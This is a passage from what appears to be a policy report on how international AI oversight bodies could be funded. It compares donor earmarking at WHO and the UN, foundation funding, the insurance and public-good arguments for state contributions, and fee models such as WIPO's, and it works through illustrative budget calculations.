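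IPCC authors also donate a large amount of time. If 600 scientists each gave 300 hours to a round of reports, they would contribute about 100 working years, worth $10 million at $100,000 a year. That is more than the IPCC's annual budget of about $9 million. This arrangement favours authors whose employers can spare them. Some governments say their scientists struggle to take time off for unpaid IPCC work and cite this as a reason to publish later, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

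Donating gives a state little control over the panel's decisions, as the timetable dispute shows. Members decide by consensus where possible, so a state can hold up a decision whether or not it has paid anything. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and others wanted to publish two of the main reports in 2029, too late for the UN's 2028 review of climate action. A donor that wanted the reports by 2028 would not have got them any sooner by doubling its gift. Members suspended their October 2026 session without agreeing on a timetable or a budget, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). They later settled the 2027 budget but put off the timetable until March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

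### What donors get from earmarking

Donors gain more control when they earmark money for a particular project. In their first decades, the UN's technical assistance programmes took voluntary money but did not allow earmarks. That began to change in the 1960s, after countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for particular purposes. These countries did not mean to change how the UN was governed, according to Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, but about 40 years later earmarked gifts had become dominant. By 2023 such gifts made up roughly 81% of the UN's development and humanitarian assistance, according to Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*.

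Almost 200 governments have to agree on a core budget, and it may give low priority to what a large contributor wants. The contributor can instead hold down the core budget and pay separately for its priorities through earmarked funding, as E-International Relations describes. It can also defend spending on a clinic or a training course to its parliament more easily than a share of general running costs. Sometimes the motive is personal. Senator Mitch McConnell, who had polio as a child, supported the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate the disease.

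Some donors ask for more than a choice of project. Daugirdas reports that governments have made gifts to the World Health Organization (WHO) on the condition that it hire their nationals, or have tried to stop it from spending the money in countries they have sanctioned. WHO's lawyers screen agreements for such terms, but unwritten understandings are harder to catch. Daugirdas cites earlier research linking American funding of the UN Development Programme to the nationality of its head.

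### How the World Health Organization tried to regain control

WHO's members set its programme, but donors could decide which parts to fund. In 2012 its Director-General, Margaret Chan, complained that this "lets resources drive priorities". At the time, members approved only the part of the budget their dues paid for. From 2013 they approved the whole budget and limited the gifts WHO could collect for each of six areas of work.

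These ceilings could stop a popular programme from growing far beyond the plan, but they could not make donors fund an unpopular one. WHO had tried to solve that problem around 2004 by creating a category of gifts that its Director-General could spend freely, but in 2016–17 only 4% of voluntary contributions came in that form. Officials then settled for asking donors to earmark their gifts for broader regions or subjects.

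WHO also depended heavily on a few donors. According to Harris and Deb, the United States gave $893 million in 2018–19, around 15% of the budget, and the Gates Foundation gave $531 million. This made the foundation the second-largest contributor, although it was a private body with no vote in WHO.

In May 2022, WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in stages until these equalled half of the 2022–23 budget for its core programmes, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% increase in 2023 and another in 2025, which together raise dues by 44%. But in January 2025 the United States, which owed 22% of the dues, announced that it would leave. If the other members did not cover its share, WHO's income from dues would end up only about 12% higher than before the first increase.

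WHO also lost voluntary contributions from the United States, and was among the UN bodies that shrank and reorganised after the Trump administration withheld such money, according to The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026). Higher dues protect an organisation from a member that stays and wants to pick its projects, but they help much less when a large member leaves, because it stops paying both dues and voluntary contributions.

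### Do donors steer what they fund?

Donors who earmark their contributions direct how an organisation spends them, but it is harder to show that donors change what the organisation finds or publishes.

The best evidence is a case from 2016, when the UN put the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on a published list of parties to conflict that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for humanitarian and counterterrorism programmes, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list. He then told reporters that he had been warned countries would "defund many UN programmes" and that he had to think of the children who would suffer.

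The donations under threat paid for other programmes under the same Secretary-General, not for the list, so a secure budget for the people who compiled it would not have protected it. An AI inspectorate inside the UN would be exposed to the same pressure even if dues covered every salary. A government could offer to keep paying for food aid if the inspectors softened a report.

Other examples are weaker. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80% of the budget of the UN's counterterrorism office, and commentators blamed this for the office's lack of interest in human rights abuses. They may be right, but many governments dislike criticism of their security services, so the office might have been just as quiet if compulsory dues had funded it. The UN's human rights office is a counterexample. Voluntary contributions made up 63% of its $179 million budget in 2019, and Daugirdas notes that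 its head still criticises member states fairly often.

*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) finds that large contributors steer money towards preferred partners in institutions where larger contributions bring more votes, but finds no such pattern at the UN. This is evidence against favouritism in how UN money is distributed, but it doesn't rule out other favours to donors, such as the deletion from a list in the Yemen case.

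The best-known accusation concerns COVID-19. Curl reports that some observers thought WHO was slow to declare a global emergency because it feared upsetting China and losing Chinese gifts. WHO generally avoids criticising governments in public. Its reports on how well countries follow the international rules on disease outbreaks do not name the countries, and Daugirdas thinks dependence on gifts may be part of the reason.

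But WHO depended more on the United States and the Gates Foundation, which both gave more than China. WHO also needed China's permission to send in experts. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly complained that China had taken too long to accept help and asked it to "let us in as soon as possible" next time. The need for access would have given WHO the same reason to be polite even if dues had funded it entirely. The claim that Chinese gifts made WHO polite is a guess about motive, and the need for access explains the same behaviour.

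Brundtland spoke out in the last months of her term, and Ban was also close to leaving when he described the pressure on him. In 2017 the UN's human rights chief, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, decided not to seek a second term because he feared that asking governments for votes would make him less outspoken. Officials can need many things from governments besides money. A single long term for the head of an AI body might protect its independence as effectively as some funding rules would.

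### Rules for accepting gifts

WHO and other organisations mostly handle these risks informally. A manager may try to avoid relying on one donor for a project, but no written rule obliges the next manager to do the same. Daugirdas argues that such habits are too weak, because officials asking for money have little power to refuse donors' conditions. Voluntary funding also encourages short staff contracts, so the people who know the unwritten rules keep leaving.

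She suggests several formal ones. An organisation could require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share that any one donor provides, and list the conditions it will not accept. It could also publish the terms of a gift and specify who must approve it. She offers these as options because she thinks organisations should disclose their existing practices before anyone drafts detailed regulations.

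An invented trust fund for AI monitoring shows how they might work. It needs $20 million a year and receives exactly that in pledges.

| Donor | Yearly pledge | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| American foundation | $9.0 million | None |
| Host government | $4.0 million | Half the staff must be its nationals |
| Gulf government | $3.0 million | No reports on companies based there |
| European government | $2.0 million | Only for work on cyberattacks |
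| Asian government | $1.5 million | None |
| Five small states | $0.5 million in total | None |

The fund refuses any condition about whom it hires or which companies it examines. The host government drops its demand, but the Gulf government withdraws, which leaves $17 million. The European earmark is acceptable because members had already approved work on cyberattacks. But the fund requires three donors for each project, so officials must persuade two more donors to join.

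The cap causes far more trouble. The foundation provides 53% of the remaining money. If no donor may supply more than a quarter of what the fund receives, officials must cut the foundation's gift. That shrinks the total, which pushes the host government's share above a quarter, so its gift must be cut too. Both end up giving $2 million, and the fund has $8 million instead of $17 million. If the rule instead limits each donor to a quarter of the planned $20 million, the foundation can give $5 million and the fund has $13 million, although the foundation then provides 38% of the actual income. Whoever drafts the cap should know that this choice of wording changes the fund's income by $5 million a year.

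A strict cap does not make the fund's income safer, because it gives the fund $8 million from the start, the same amount it would have without a cap if the foundation left. Officials could instead accept the foundation's whole $9 million and spend it on equipment, temporary projects and a reserve, while paying permanent staff only from the other $8 million. That would partly meet Curl's principle that an AI body should be able to perform its core functions if every gift disappeared. It would not remove the foundation's influence, since the director would still be reluctant to annoy a donor that paid for half the work.

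A cap that tightened over time might be a reasonable compromise. If it started at half of actual income, the foundation could give $8 million in the first year, bringing total income to $16 million. The foundation would also have a reason to recruit other donors, because each extra dollar from them would allow it to give another dollar. The cap could fall to a quarter once enough donors had joined.

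Donations to the UN climate secretariat's fund for supplementary activities suggest that the invented numbers are plausible. By 31 August 2026 the fund had received $37.0 million from 19 donors, including $12.05 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, according to UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). A cap of 25% of income per donor would have cost the fund $3.7 million. A 20% cap would also have limited Germany and the Wellcome Trust, and cost the fund a total of $6.9 million.

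The UN climate secretariat might be worse off without such a dominant donor. Bloomberg had promised to cover the American share of the secretariat's core budget, as tportal's *Dogovoreno povećanje proračuna UN-ova tijela za klimu od 10 posto* reported in June 2025. That share is 22%, so a foundation could replace the largest state contributor even under a 25% cap. However, this funding depends on one foundation's continued interest.

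Strict rules could also drive donors elsewhere. International organisations compete for gifts, and Daugirdas warns of a race to the bottom in which the organisation that asks the fewest questions gets the most money. Several AI bodies already compete for donors, so common rules would work better than a strict policy at one of them. Publishing the amount of each gift would be a necessary first step.

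In 2016, WHO's members adopted a rule that forbids WHO to accept money or in-kind help from private companies for setting standards. An AI body could copy this rule. It would also need a similar rule for governments, which WHO lacks, because a government may be just as keen to protect its national developer as a company is to protect itself.

### The Global Fund for AI

The largest voluntary AI fund that the UN has proposed would build countries' AI capacity, not oversee AI. In July 2025 the Secretary-General published a report on this Global Fund for AI, which would have an initial target of $1–3 billion. It would help countries acquire basic skills, computing power, data and AI models, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The Secretary-General's report divides countries into five levels, from those with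 almost no AI capacity to those that develop AI. The fund would help some countries move up from the lowest level within two to four years.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the core money. Donors would sit on a steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the countries receiving help. Independent technical panels would assess proposed projects, and the fund would release money as projects met agreed goals. This would give donors some evidence that their money is having an effect, though a country with few engineers may need help before it can meet any goal.

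The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. A company with $300 billion of such transactions a year would give $30 million to $150 million. Twenty companies of that size paying the top rate would raise $3 billion a year. Since the scheme is voluntary, a company that joined would bear a cost that its competitors could avoid.

By February 2026, Secretary-General Guterres was asking for the full $3 billion. In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, he described it as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. He also said that wider use of AI would benefit "the businesses building AI". This is a good reason for them to contribute, since training programmes and data centres in new markets create customers.

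Oversight has no such attraction for AI companies. Three billion dollars would pay for the illustrative inspectorate of 150 staff for about 52 years. But a company would probably rather fund a computing centre that uses its products than an inspector who examines them, and governments with large AI industries have a similar preference. The Global Fund could still help oversight indirectly, because a country with its own AI experts can judge an inspector's report for itself. But officials should not assume that the fund's donors would also support oversight.

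### Foundations as the first funders of oversight

Harris and Deb proposed in 2024 that philanthropists pay for an "Interim International AI Institution" without waiting for governments. They suggested a gift in the tens of millions of dollars for the first three years. The institution would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place to help lawmakers write compatible AI laws, develop a model system for licensing AI, and find ways to detect harm. The UN could then take it over.

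The price is plausible, since 55 experts at $300,000 a year each would cost about $50 million over three years, before rent and travel. The main argument for the plan is that foundations can decide in months what governments negotiate for years. The plan's two proponents also think that governments hesitate to restrain their own industries before other governments do, so someone outside government has to bring them together.

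Harris and Deb offer Turner's gift as a precedent, but it supports only part of this. Turner gave money to an organisation that already had members and a mandate. The new institution would have neither, and it would help write rules for lawmakers to adopt. Harris and Deb recognise this problem. They chose the word "interim" because they think a lasting body needs a democratic mandate, and they want checks on its funders. Deb also worked for the Omidyar Network, which might be asked to fund such a project, so he was unusually well placed to judge what foundations could do but also had some stake in the conclusion.

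The handover is the weakest part of the plan. After three years the UN would have to pay about $17 million a year, which it would struggle to do with its present finances. If it asked the original donors to continue, the interim arrangement would become permanent. Founders could avoid this by having governments agree at the start to take over a rising share of the costs, though this would lose some of the speed that makes the proposal attractive.

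Bollinger and colleagues also favour foundations as the main funders of their proposed body, which would watch for AI systems outside human control. They argue that a foundation can plan beyond the next election and has no national industry to protect. Having no industry to protect matters because the body would have to monitor AI in its funders' home countries as well as abroad, and a government might prefer it to look only at foreign systems.

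Relying on foundations has drawbacks. Their trustees are unelected and can change their priorities faster than voters can change a government. The foundations interested in AI safety are concentrated in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, and have their own views about which risks matter. A monitoring body that depended on them might focus on the dangers they already feared. Money from other regions could bring other interests, such as those of foundations close to Gulf or Chinese institutions.

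Bollinger and colleagues therefore want to limit the share that any funder, or any group of funders from one region, can provide. They also want governments to contribute jointly through international bodies. A regional limit would be hard to meet. If American and British foundations could provide at most half of a $20 million annual budget, the body would have to find at least $10 million elsewhere every year.

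The total may also be ambitious. Harris and Deb estimated that American private foundations gave at least $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That is around $17 million a year for all governance and policy work, roughly what this one monitoring body would need. Their database was incomplete and giving may have grown since, but a few foundations would probably have to provide most of the money at first, which the limit is meant to prevent.

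AI companies' money can also reach a monitoring body through a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose donor recommends where the money goes. Bollinger and colleagues would treat such gifts as cautiously as direct payments from the companies. To apply this rule, officials would have to ask each foundation where its money came from and be prepared to refuse gifts from any that would not answer.

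## The argument that states should pay for oversight as insurance

Foundations might fund an oversight body for its first few years, but a permanent one needs money from governments. A finance minister may well ask why she should pay inspectors to prevent a disaster that has never happened. The obvious answer is that the payment is like insurance. A householder pays a few hundred dollars a year to insure against fire and doesn't feel cheated if there isn't one.

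Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe could harm every state, including those that build no AI.
2. International oversight would make such a catastrophe less likely.
3. Oversight costs little compared with the losses it could prevent.
4. Each state should therefore pay a share of the cost, as it would pay an insurance premium.

### Who makes the argument

Jerome Glenn has campaigned for a UN agency to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to match or exceed human abilities on most kinds of problems. He runs the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, and chaired an expert panel on AGI for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly.

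He and his colleagues clearly hold the first premise. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* says that an AGI deployed by one actor "could affect everyone", and mentions effects on finance, public information and military deterrence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, is blunter: "We're all in this boat together – if it goes badly, we're all doomed."

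Some dangers would affect states differently, however. Glenn (2026) lists cyberattacks on power grids and the loss of human control, but also the concentration of wealth and power in a few countries. He quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that expected to lead might see that concentration as a benefit, and would be unlikely to pay a premium to avoid it.

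On the second premise, Glenn cites the Cold War, when fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led rivals to agree on limits. That example is evidence that rivals can reach agreements, but not that a UN agency would make AI safer. Glenn asks for a study of whether such an agency is feasible.

He does not say in the essay who should pay for it, or compare the payment to insurance. His organisation, the Millennium Project, did not ask about funding in the survey for its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), in which about 230 people rated dozens of possible rules and five models of governance, though one respondent wanted a worldwide control board that was "not very expensive". Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wrote about "apocalypse insurance" in 2023, but wanted AI developers to pay for it. The four-step argument above is therefore a reconstruction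 of a case for charging states, not a summary of Glenn's argument.

### Insurance pays after a loss

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to deal with a possible loss. A fire policy pays the householder after a fire. A sprinkler makes a fire less destructive and safe wiring makes one less likely to start, but neither is insurance in the ordinary sense.

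AI oversight is mostly prevention, like safe wiring in a building. Inspectors try to find a dangerous model before it causes harm. An incident response team would help limit the damage, as a sprinkler does in a fire. Unlike an insurance policyholder, a state that had paid its dues for 20 years would have no right to compensation if a catastrophe happened anyway.

Governments have tried real insurance against a global threat. In 2017 the World Bank set up a facility that sold bonds to investors and promised poor countries money if an outbreak met certain conditions. COVID-19 met those conditions at the end of March 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic, and the facility paid out about $196 million to 64 countries. The money was useful, but it arrived after the virus had spread around the world, and the facility had done nothing to stop that spread.

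An AI version would have a bigger problem, because if one accident hit every country at once, they would all claim together. Ordinary insurers can rebuild one burnt house because thousands of other policyholders had no fire that year. A fund that saved $200 million a year would need 50,000 years to collect $10 trillion. And if people permanently lost control of AI, there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation. When the Millennium Project (2026) released its report on AGI in August, Glenn warned that if the world gets the starting conditions wrong, "there may be no second chance". The possibility of such a loss is a reason to spend on prevention, but a promise of compensation for it would be worthless.

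One respondent to the Millennium Project's survey suggested an international court that could impose sanctions or seek compensation for the most damaging violations, and 40% of respondents gave very high marks to a proposal to clarify national liability laws. Clearer liability laws might make whoever caused a smaller accident pay for it. They would be separate from the dues, and a victim could claim compensation whether or not its government had paid them.

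The difference between insurance and prevention also affects how much a government should be willing to spend. People sensibly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because a payout is worth most when they have lost everything. But a state that pays for inspectors might still suffer the catastrophe, and would then be slightly worse off than if it had saved the money. Ehrlich and Becker noted that the case for prevention therefore depends much less on how strongly someone dislikes risk. A minister has to show that the expected benefit of oversight is larger than its cost, and cannot excuse a shortfall by saying that insurance usually costs more than it pays out.

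### How much risk the body must remove

An illustrative body costs $200 million a year, well within the range for enforcing standards in Curl's primer for Lawfare, and tries to prevent an AI catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. That is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The body breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points:

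$200 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00002, or 0.002%

In other words, it must prevent one such catastrophe every 50,000 years on average, or one every 5,000 years if the loss were only $1 trillion.

How hard this is depends on how large the danger was to begin with. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the body has to remove one-fiftieth of it to break even. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the body costs more than it saves even if it removes the danger completely. Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are that unlikely can accept the arithmetic and still oppose paying.

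If the body lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points, its work is worth $1 billion a year, five times its cost. A state that would bear 4% of the loss gains $40 million a year and pays an $8 million share. Most finance ministers would welcome such a programme if they believed the figures.

### Why a good bargain can go unfunded

But the state gets most of the $40 million even if it doesn't pay. If benefits are proportional to the budget, withholding $8 million reduces the world's protection by $40 million, but the state loses only 4% of that, or $1.6 million.

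| | The state pays | The state withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Its payment | $8.0 million | $0 |
| The body's budget | $200 million | $192 million |
| Benefit to the world | $1,000 million | $960 million |
| Benefit to the state | $40.0 million | $38.4 million |
| **The state's net gain** | **$32.0 million** | **$38.4 million** |

The state is $6.4 million better off if it withholds its contribution. If the world consisted of 25 such states and each reasoned this way, the body would have no budget and every state would miss out on a net gain of $32 million. This could happen even if every government accepted the insurance argument and had no objection to the inspectors.

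Economists expect this with any global public good, which benefits all countries whether or not they paid for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that nobody can exclude others from such a good, and that one country's use leaves just as much for the rest. Their examples include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. A lower risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition well, since inspectors who stopped an AI system from attacking the world's banks would protect every bank's customers.

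Blomquist and colleagues find the same problem among companies. A developer pays the full cost of making its model safer, but much of the benefit goes to others. The developer therefore has reason to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone, and its government may have reason to allow this.

The comparison with insurance fails when a treasury is deciding whether to keep paying for oversight. A state that stops paying loses almost nothing unless other states stop too, whereas a householder who cancels her policy loses her own cover.

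### Whether a large state would pay alone

A large enough state might pay for the body regardless of what the others did. In the example, each dollar spent produces $5 of protection for the world, so a state that bears more than a fifth of the loss gets back more than it spends. Olson and Zeckhauser described this in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and found that NATO's larger members tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence, while smaller members relied on them.

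However, the large state would stop paying sooner than would be best for the world. A more realistic assumption is that inspectors visit the most worrying developers first, so later money achieves less. The table below splits the $200 million into four parts, each achieving less than the one before, which together still lower the yearly probability by 0.01 points.

| Part of the budget | Fall in yearly probability | Worth to the world | Worth to a state bearing 22% | Worth to a state bearing 4% |
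|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50 million | 0.0050 points | $500 million | $110 million | $20 million |
| Second $50 million | 0.0030 points | $300 million | $66 million | $12 million |
| Third $50 million | 0.0015 points | $150 million | $33 million | $6 million |
| Fourth $50 million | 0.0005 points | $50 million | $11 million | $2 million |

The large state buys the first two parts, because each is worth more to it than $50 million. It won't buy the third, although the world would gain three times the cost. The smaller state would not buy even the first part alone, but it gets $32 million of protection that the large state has paid for. The body receives $100 million a year, all of it from one state.

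For AI, that paymaster would probably be the United States, and the body would spend much of its time inspecting American companies. Blomquist and colleagues note that great powers might provide some safety while pursuing their own interests, for example by enforcing standards that preserve their technological lead. They also warn that powers acting separately could worsen the race between them. A smaller state that relied on US funding would have to accept US priorities.

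Actual government spending does not fit the theory very well. Britain pays only about 4% of the UN's bill, so on these figures it should wait for someone else to pay. Yet it spends far more on its national testing institute than the United States spends on its own institute. Britain presumably gets benefits that other countries do not share, such as expert advice for its ministers and influence over how others regulate AI. Governments may therefore pay for oversight they control even when they would not pay for a shared body.

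### Paying only if others pay

States could agree that nobody pays until enough others have joined. Suppose a treaty takes effect only when its members account for 75% of the UN scale, and the United States stays out. The remaining states account for 78%, so Britain, at 3.991%, can stop the treaty by refusing to join. Britain would then get no protection, whereas if it joins, it pays about $8 million and receives about $31 million of protection from a body with a $156 million budget.

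Germany, Japan and China are in the same position, but a state that owes less than 3% can still stay out safely if everyone else joins. Raising the threshold to 80% would not help, because it would give the United States a veto over the project.

The condition works less well once the body exists. If Britain joined and then stopped paying, the others would be foolish to close a body that still produced $5 of protection for every dollar they spent, and Britain would know that.

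The other members could instead threaten to cut their own payments by $4 for each dollar a member withheld, but this milder threat has the same weakness. If the state with a 4% share withheld its $8 million, the budget would fall by $40 million and the state would lose $8 million of protection, so it would gain nothing. But the others would give up about $154 million of protection to save $32 million. Conditional payment therefore works well for founding a body but not for collecting its dues years later.

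### Benefits for members only

Another reply is to give members something that others cannot have. Economists call such a benefit a club good, and Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples. An oversight body cannot limit a safer world to its members, but it could limit access to training, testing software or computing time. In the example, the state with a 4% share saves $6.4 million a year by not paying, so it has a financial reason to pay if it values the members' benefits at more than that.

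The Millennium Project's survey included an ambitious version of this idea, in which states would put the most powerful AI chips into a few computing centres under international supervision and every member of the treaty would have equal access to them. Of the 180 people who rated it, 42% expected its effectiveness to be high or very high, and 36% expected it to be low or very low. One respondent suggested offering early access to advanced chips and research to anyone who agreed to monitoring.

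Shared computing would attract countries that have little of their own. But the countries the body most needs already have the chips, so they would be paying for this benefit rather than receiving it. Sharing safety work would also create a security problem because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some of it makes AI more capable. A tool that finds weaknesses in a model, for instance, might help its user exploit them. Members might therefore have to withhold the most useful benefits from one another.

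### Ozone, pandemics and asteroids

Governments have paid for protection against shared dangers before, with very different results.

The ozone layer is the encouraging case. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying it, and every UN member eventually joined. A large state had good reason to act even alone. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the phase-out would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths over a very long period, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined.

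The treaty also used both of the other replies to free riding. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Members then restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they added a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, with richer members paying according to the UN scale. They agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

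An AI treaty could copy these rules, but no government has an estimate for AI oversight comparable to the American one. In 1988 an American official could show that the ozone treaty was worth many times its cost to the United States alone. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for the chemicals, while advanced AI has no substitute that would remove the risk and preserve developers' profits.

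Pandemic preparedness is a better guide to what happens when a danger is real but the benefits of preparing for it are widely shared. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world almost $14 trillion in lost output through 2024, more than the catastrophe in the example. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that year that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for the next pandemic. When a new Pandemic Fund opened in November, governments and foundations had pledged about $1.4 billion, enough to cover about seven weeks of that gap.

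Some governments no doubt spent more on vaccines and laboratories at home, which protect their own voters first. But states had just suffered a loss as large as the hypothetical one in the insurance argument, and they still left most of the international bill unpaid. This suggests that even a frightening AI accident might not solve the funding problem.

The United States funds the telescopes that have found the great majority of known near-Earth asteroids. NASA's Inspector General reported in 2014 that the agency's budget for finding and tracking them had grown from $4 million to $40 million in five years. The UN encouraged a warning network in 2013, but the network mainly links observatories that others already pay for. As the theory predicts, a country paying alone did less than it might have. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the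 end of 2020, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin.

Asteroid detection is also politically easy. A telescope in Arizona can find an asteroid that threatens India without India's permission, but an AI inspector needs permission to enter a foreign laboratory, so one rich government could not do the whole job alone. AI oversight also affects companies that make money by building more powerful systems, and asteroid detection has no similar commercial conflict.

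### Three ways to set the premium

Insurers usually charge more to customers who have more to lose or are more likely to cause a loss. Governments also have to consider who can afford to pay. These three principles lead to very different bills. The table uses population as a proxy for exposure to harm, the UN scale for ability to pay, and the shares of computing power assumed earlier for the risk each country creates.

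| Share of a $200 million budget | Exposure (population) | Ability to pay (UN scale) | Risk created (assumed computing power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $8.4 million | $44.0 million | $140 million |
| China | $34.4 million | $40.0 million | $30 million |
| Bangladesh | $4.3 million | $0.02 million | Almost nothing |

Charging states by their exposure is closest to how an ordinary premium works, but it produces the strangest result. If exposure is measured by the number of people who could be hurt, Bangladesh would pay more than half as much as the United States, and over 200 times its bill on the UN scale. Exposure could instead be measured by income, since rich countries have more property to lose. The bills would then be much more like those on the UN scale, but a Bangladeshi's death would count for less than an American's. That may be tolerable for dividing a bill, but it is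 an ugly way to describe the body's purpose.

Charging states by ability to pay avoids both problems, but it weakens the comparison with insurance, because fire insurers don't set premiums by the customer's income. Supporters would have to defend it as a fair way to pay for a shared service, which is how most governments defend their taxes.

The fairest principle is probably to charge those who create the risk. A country with no AI industry could reasonably ask why it should insure itself against someone else's experiments. Blomquist and colleagues make the related point that collective responsibility must not reduce the accountability of leading developers and the states with the most power over them. They also argue that safety requirements should not hold back poorer countries' development.

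But computing power is only a rough measure of risk. A country with careful developers would pay as much as one with reckless developers if both had the same number of chips. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can encourage prevention when customers who take more care pay lower premiums. A charge on computing power includes no such discount, so it might raise money without making anyone safer. Inspectors could eventually offer discounts for good safety practices, perhaps through charges on developers, but they would first need reliable ways to judge those practices.

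### When nobody knows the probabilities

A sceptic can object that every probability in this argument is invented. Fire insurers have records of millions of houses, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. The 0.01 percentage points in the example is an assumption. Supporters of an oversight body could just as easily have chosen 0.001, which would make the body a bad investment.

The best reply is that a minister who accepts the $10 trillion loss estimate can decide without the exact figure. She only has to judge whether the body would lower the yearly probability by more than 0.002 points. That is still a guess, but refusing to pay would also rest on one. Governments make similar judgements about wars and financial crises, for which the records are not much better.

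Uncertainty also makes the first, cheaper stages of oversight more valuable. Glenn wants a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give governments early warnings. If it found that the danger was much smaller than feared, members could cancel the inspectorate and save $200 million a year. This is a stronger argument for paying for assessment before anyone knows the odds than for committing to a full inspectorate.

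### When the body may not work

The second premise is the hardest to defend, because an international body can spend its whole budget without making anyone safer. Some participants in the Millennium Project's survey argued that the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or to enforce pledges on greenhouse gases, so there was little reason to expect success with AGI. One added that AGI would be much harder to inspect than land mines and chemical weapons, which inspectors can see. When participants rated a system led by a UN AGI agency, 47% expected high or very high effectiveness and a quarter expected low or very low.

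According to the Millennium Project, most participants replied that everyone shared the danger and that some form of global governance would be necessary. This doesn't answer the objection, because the need for governance is not evidence that the proposed form would work.

A better reply includes the chance of failure in the calculation. If the body has a one-in-five chance of lowering the yearly probability by 0.01 points, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected effect is 0.002 points, which is just enough to break even. Supporters can therefore be quite pessimistic about whether the body will work and still favour paying for it.

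States should also count the chance that the body does harm. One survey respondent feared that compulsory registration would drive developers to work in secret. The body might also leak dangerous knowledge, or reassure governments about a model it had not understood. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the body lowers the probability by 0.01 points, a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount, and a 60% chance that it does nothing. The expected reduction is again 0.002 points, so the body needs to be more likely to work than before to break even.

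Members could test the inspectors before approving the full budget. They could ask a cooperative developer to hide faults in some models, then count how many the inspectors found. They could also let the body's mandate expire unless they renewed it, much as one respondent wanted time limits on an agency's rules. A body that failed its tests would then lose its funding for poor performance, which is a better reason than a dispute over dues.

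### When the loss is so large that any sum seems justified

The argument can also justify implausibly large budgets. If an AI catastrophe could end humanity's whole future, a supporter can put the loss at $10 trillion or at a thousand times as much. With the larger figure, the same 0.002 points would justify a body that cost $200 billion a year. Philosophers call such reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed robber persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the robber will keep the promise, the robber can offset that doubt by promising more.

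One reply is that states should set the budget by the work that needs doing. A larger potential loss makes each useful inspection more valuable, but it does not increase the number of developers to inspect. Once the body has enough staff to examine every important model thoroughly, another billion dollars would buy very little, however large the potential loss.

Supporters should also explain how the money would lower the probability of disaster. If that probability is very small, such as one in a billion, nobody can tell whether a new inspectorate would reduce or increase it, so multiplying it by a vast loss does not show that the inspectorate is worth funding. The argument is more convincing when it relies on a plausible chance of a large but ordinary disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and banks in many countries.

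The minister could instead give the same $200 million to pandemic preparedness, where the loss has already happened once and doctors know a good deal about what would help. Supporters of an AI body would have to persuade her that their inspectors would do more good with the money.

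## Fees and levies paid by companies

AI companies, rather than taxpayers, could pay for the inspectors who oversee them. These companies create the risk, and the largest have plenty of money. An international body can't tax companies, but it can sell them a service or charge for access to something they need. States can also agree by treaty to make companies pay under national law.

### Patent applicants pay for a service

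WIPO, the UN's patent and trademark agency, gets almost all its income from fees for its services. An inventor who wants patents in many countries can file one international application, which gives her about 18 extra months to decide which countries are worth the expense. She pays WIPO's fee through a national or regional patent office, which may also charge for its own work. WIPO listed that fee at 1,330 Swiss francs on 1 January 2026.

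The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million Swiss francs over two years, including 717.7 million from 560,100 international patent applications, or about 1,280 francs each. Trademark and design fees supply most of the rest. Member states' dues come to 35.2 million francs, less than 4% of the total.

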